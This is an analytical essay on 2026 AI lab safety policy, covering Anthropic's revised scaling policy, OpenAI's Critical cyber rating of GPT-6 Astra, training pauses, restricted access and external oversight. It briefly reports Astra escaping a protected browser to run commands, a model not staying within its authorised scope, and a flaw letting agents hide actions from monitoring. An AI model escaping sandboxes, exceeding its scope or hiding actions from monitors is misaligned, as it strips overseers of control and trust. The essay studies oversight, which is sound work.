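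Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the pledge on 24 February 2026, after it had been in place for 29 months. The policy now relies on a roadmap of safety work, reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, and outside review. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing an all-or-nothing trigger with more flexible responses. By 26 May Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

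Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could do harm. It argued that if one developer stopped and others continued without strong precautions, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted by Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). If Anthropic were three months ahead of a careless rival and paused alone for six months, the rival would catch up halfway through the pause and be three months ahead by the end.

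The company had also hoped that the industry would agree about the risks, but it had not. In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*). One board member quoted by Semafor preferred the new policy to tying the company to the mast. But Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would later want to steer towards the Sirens. A pledge to pause is useful for the same reason, because a company makes it before it has a product it badly wants to release.

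The argument about careless rivals has some force, but Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too. In practice, the pledge lasted only as long as Anthropic expected others to make similar ones. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some conclude that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic could reply that the policy has always been voluntary and that regular updates were part of it from the beginning. But if the company can delete a promise by updating a document, anyone relying on that promise depends on the company's continued willingness to keep it.

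### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help.
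- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, because it could do damage from inside the company without any malicious user.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in Astra (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In later tests Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer after the browser had only opened a file. OpenAI rated the model Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, 27 days after the first warning, as "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

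Even with this rating, OpenAI could release Astra if its safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and OpenAI itself judged that they would. In a test of attempts to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring of models uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The safeguards also make the product less convenient for customers, because they may wrongly slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). A company that ignored its own framework would probably not have accepted these drawbacks.

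OpenAI therefore seems to have followed its rule, though the rule gave it a lot of discretion. On 18 August, while still assessing Astra, it announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. That change will probably make the framework stricter, but OpenAI could just as easily weaken it.

### What the companies paused

Both companies also stopped some of their own training in 2026:

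| Company | What it stopped | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Late July | Two weeks later |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | November | January 2027 at the earliest |

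OpenAI paused AI training after the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety. OpenAI had already suspended internal access to a model designed for long tasks, after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed (OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026)). Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls while the largest run was on hold. As of 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of other workloads to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

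The second pause was broader but shorter. Kahn reports that OpenAI promised to continue it until the company had confirmed that the gap in its network restrictions was closed and had tested the system further. Training resumed after 11 days (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, three weeks later.

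The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back. That same month, ARC Prize listed scores for a later model, GPT-6.2, so shelving Astra evidently did not stop OpenAI from developing more capable models.

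Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Smaller research projects continue. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

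Apparently, no regulator ordered these pauses. Each company decided what to stop, and OpenAI also decided when it had met its own conditions for restarting. METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

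### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, 25 days without any progress would leave that length about 13% lower than it would otherwise have been, and a six-week delay would leave it about 21% lower. Both figures are probably too high, because neither company stopped all research and staff could use the time to prepare the next run.

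A delay is more significant when measured against a company's lead over its competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its own pause also hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

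Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. But his essay also described how Claude was helping the company replace outside software, which caused shares in several software firms to fall (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). Anthropic's investors may have been reacting to the software replacement, so the rise doesn't show that the delay did the company no financial harm.

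The delay is hard to reconcile with the argument Anthropic made in February, since it is again slowing down without assurance that its rivals will too. One explanation is that the old pledge could have required a pause of any length, whereas Anthropic won't lose its place among the leading companies in six weeks. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

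Another explanation is that Anthropic now takes the risks more seriously. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the past few months had convinced him that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi is more skeptical, and replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes sacrifices something to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

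The 2026 pauses are good evidence that companies will accept delays of several weeks for safety, but none has yet faced a delay long enough to lose its position to a competitor.

### How long restricted access keeps an ability scarce

A company can release a model but restrict access to its most dangerous abilities, instead of withholding it entirely. OpenAI did this with Astra. It planned to let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first, then admit more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

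On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a few vetted customers (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). It planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised work such as testing a client's defences. It gave those customers the older GPT-5.6 Cyber the same day. OpenAI therefore restricts its newest model the most and loosens the limits on each model when it has a better one.

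Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough estimate of how long such a restriction delays public access to comparable ability. Anthropic initially gave only a limited group access to it, and METR was testing an early version in March 2026. Astra, which was almost certainly at least as capable overall, was on general release by early September, so the public waited about six months at most for comparable general ability. The wait may well have been shorter, since several strong models came out in the summer. Comparable hacking ability has stayed restricted for longer, because OpenAI's safeguards stop ordinary customers from using Astra for advanced cybersecurity work.

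These restrictions matter much less once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same ability, because anyone can then remove its safeguards. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Adding that gap to the dates when OpenAI announced or released its models gives a rough idea of when open-weight models might catch up:

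| Starting point | Four months later | Seven months later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out critical abilities in Astra, 7 August 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 7 March 2027 |
| General release of Astra, 3 September 2026 | 3 January 2027 | 3 April 2027 |
| First customers get GPT-6 Cyber, 5 November 2026 | 5 March 2027 | 5 June 2027 |

These dates are much less certain than they look. A past average may not apply to Astra, which was a large improvement on Sol. The size of the gap also depends on the test. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was between three and seven months behind the best models on ARC-AGI-3, but more than eight months behind on ARC-AGI-2. Neither test measures hacking, and an open-weight model that matches Astra on cybersecurity exercises could still be worse at attacking a real, well-defended system.

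Scarcity could also end sooner if someone steals a model's parameters or finds a way around the safeguards on the public version. CNA reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts to misuse AI, including by groups trying to distill its models by training cheaper ones on their answers.

The timing is uncertain, but a reasonable guess is that Astra's hacking ability will become widely available in early to mid-2027. That is well within the near term, so restricting access can delay misuse, but probably not until 2031.

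Defenders could still do a lot in a few months. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The company has reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers, along with proposed fixes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says defenders may now have a brief advantage, and calls on governments to require AI companies and their customers to secure their systems.

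But software developers can take a long time to release a fix, and users can take even longer to install it. In February 2026, developers fixed the cause of a flaw in the widely used compression tool Brotli before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time. OpenAI disclosed the flaw in October, more than seven months after it was first possible to repair every copy. A lead of four to seven months over attackers would have been too short in that case.

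Restricted access also does nothing about the company's own use of the model, so it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### What outsiders can enforce

In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it risks embarrassment and political trouble rather than a penalty in court.

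It has had some effect anyway. OpenAI cited it in November when agreeing to let four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. They can get access to unreleased models, source code and training data, and question staff. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results.

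These assessors should be able to check claims that outsiders previously had to take on trust, such as whether OpenAI has repaired a sandbox. However, they work under agreements with the company they assess and apparently cannot stop a training run. They can warn OpenAI privately or publish their findings, but they depend on someone else to act.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers apply to models that companies offer in Europe, so they are better suited to dealing with a dangerous release than with an American laboratory's training run, which may go wrong long before there is a product to withdraw.

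Illinois now has a law on audits of AI developers. An audit can reveal that a company isn't following its own policy, but it prevents harm only if the company or some authority acts on the result in time. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could have legal consequences that a voluntary accord can't, though it concerns past incidents.

GovAI notes that company frameworks like Anthropic's provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Turning a promise into law makes it harder to drop. But if a law only requires a company to follow its own framework, the company can still avoid an expensive commitment by first removing it from the framework.

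Both companies now ask for rules that would bind their competitors too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. If the risks were unacceptable, authorities could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, and would keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had followed the rules.

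Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve the next one. This would slow recursive self-improvement and give people time to study the new model. Anthropic is testing a wait of only 14 days, during which it can still use the model for safety and security research if it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The proposed legal wait is probably longer because a company will accept more delay if its competitors have to wait too.

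A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, in which its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggest common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models crossed a threshold. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had already argued that developers should have to document the safety of any major reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. OpenAI resumed its own training three days later, apparently before finishing the framework for such documents.

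To measure when a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI favours combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. It also misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without getting any closer to the threshold. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them with internal code. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
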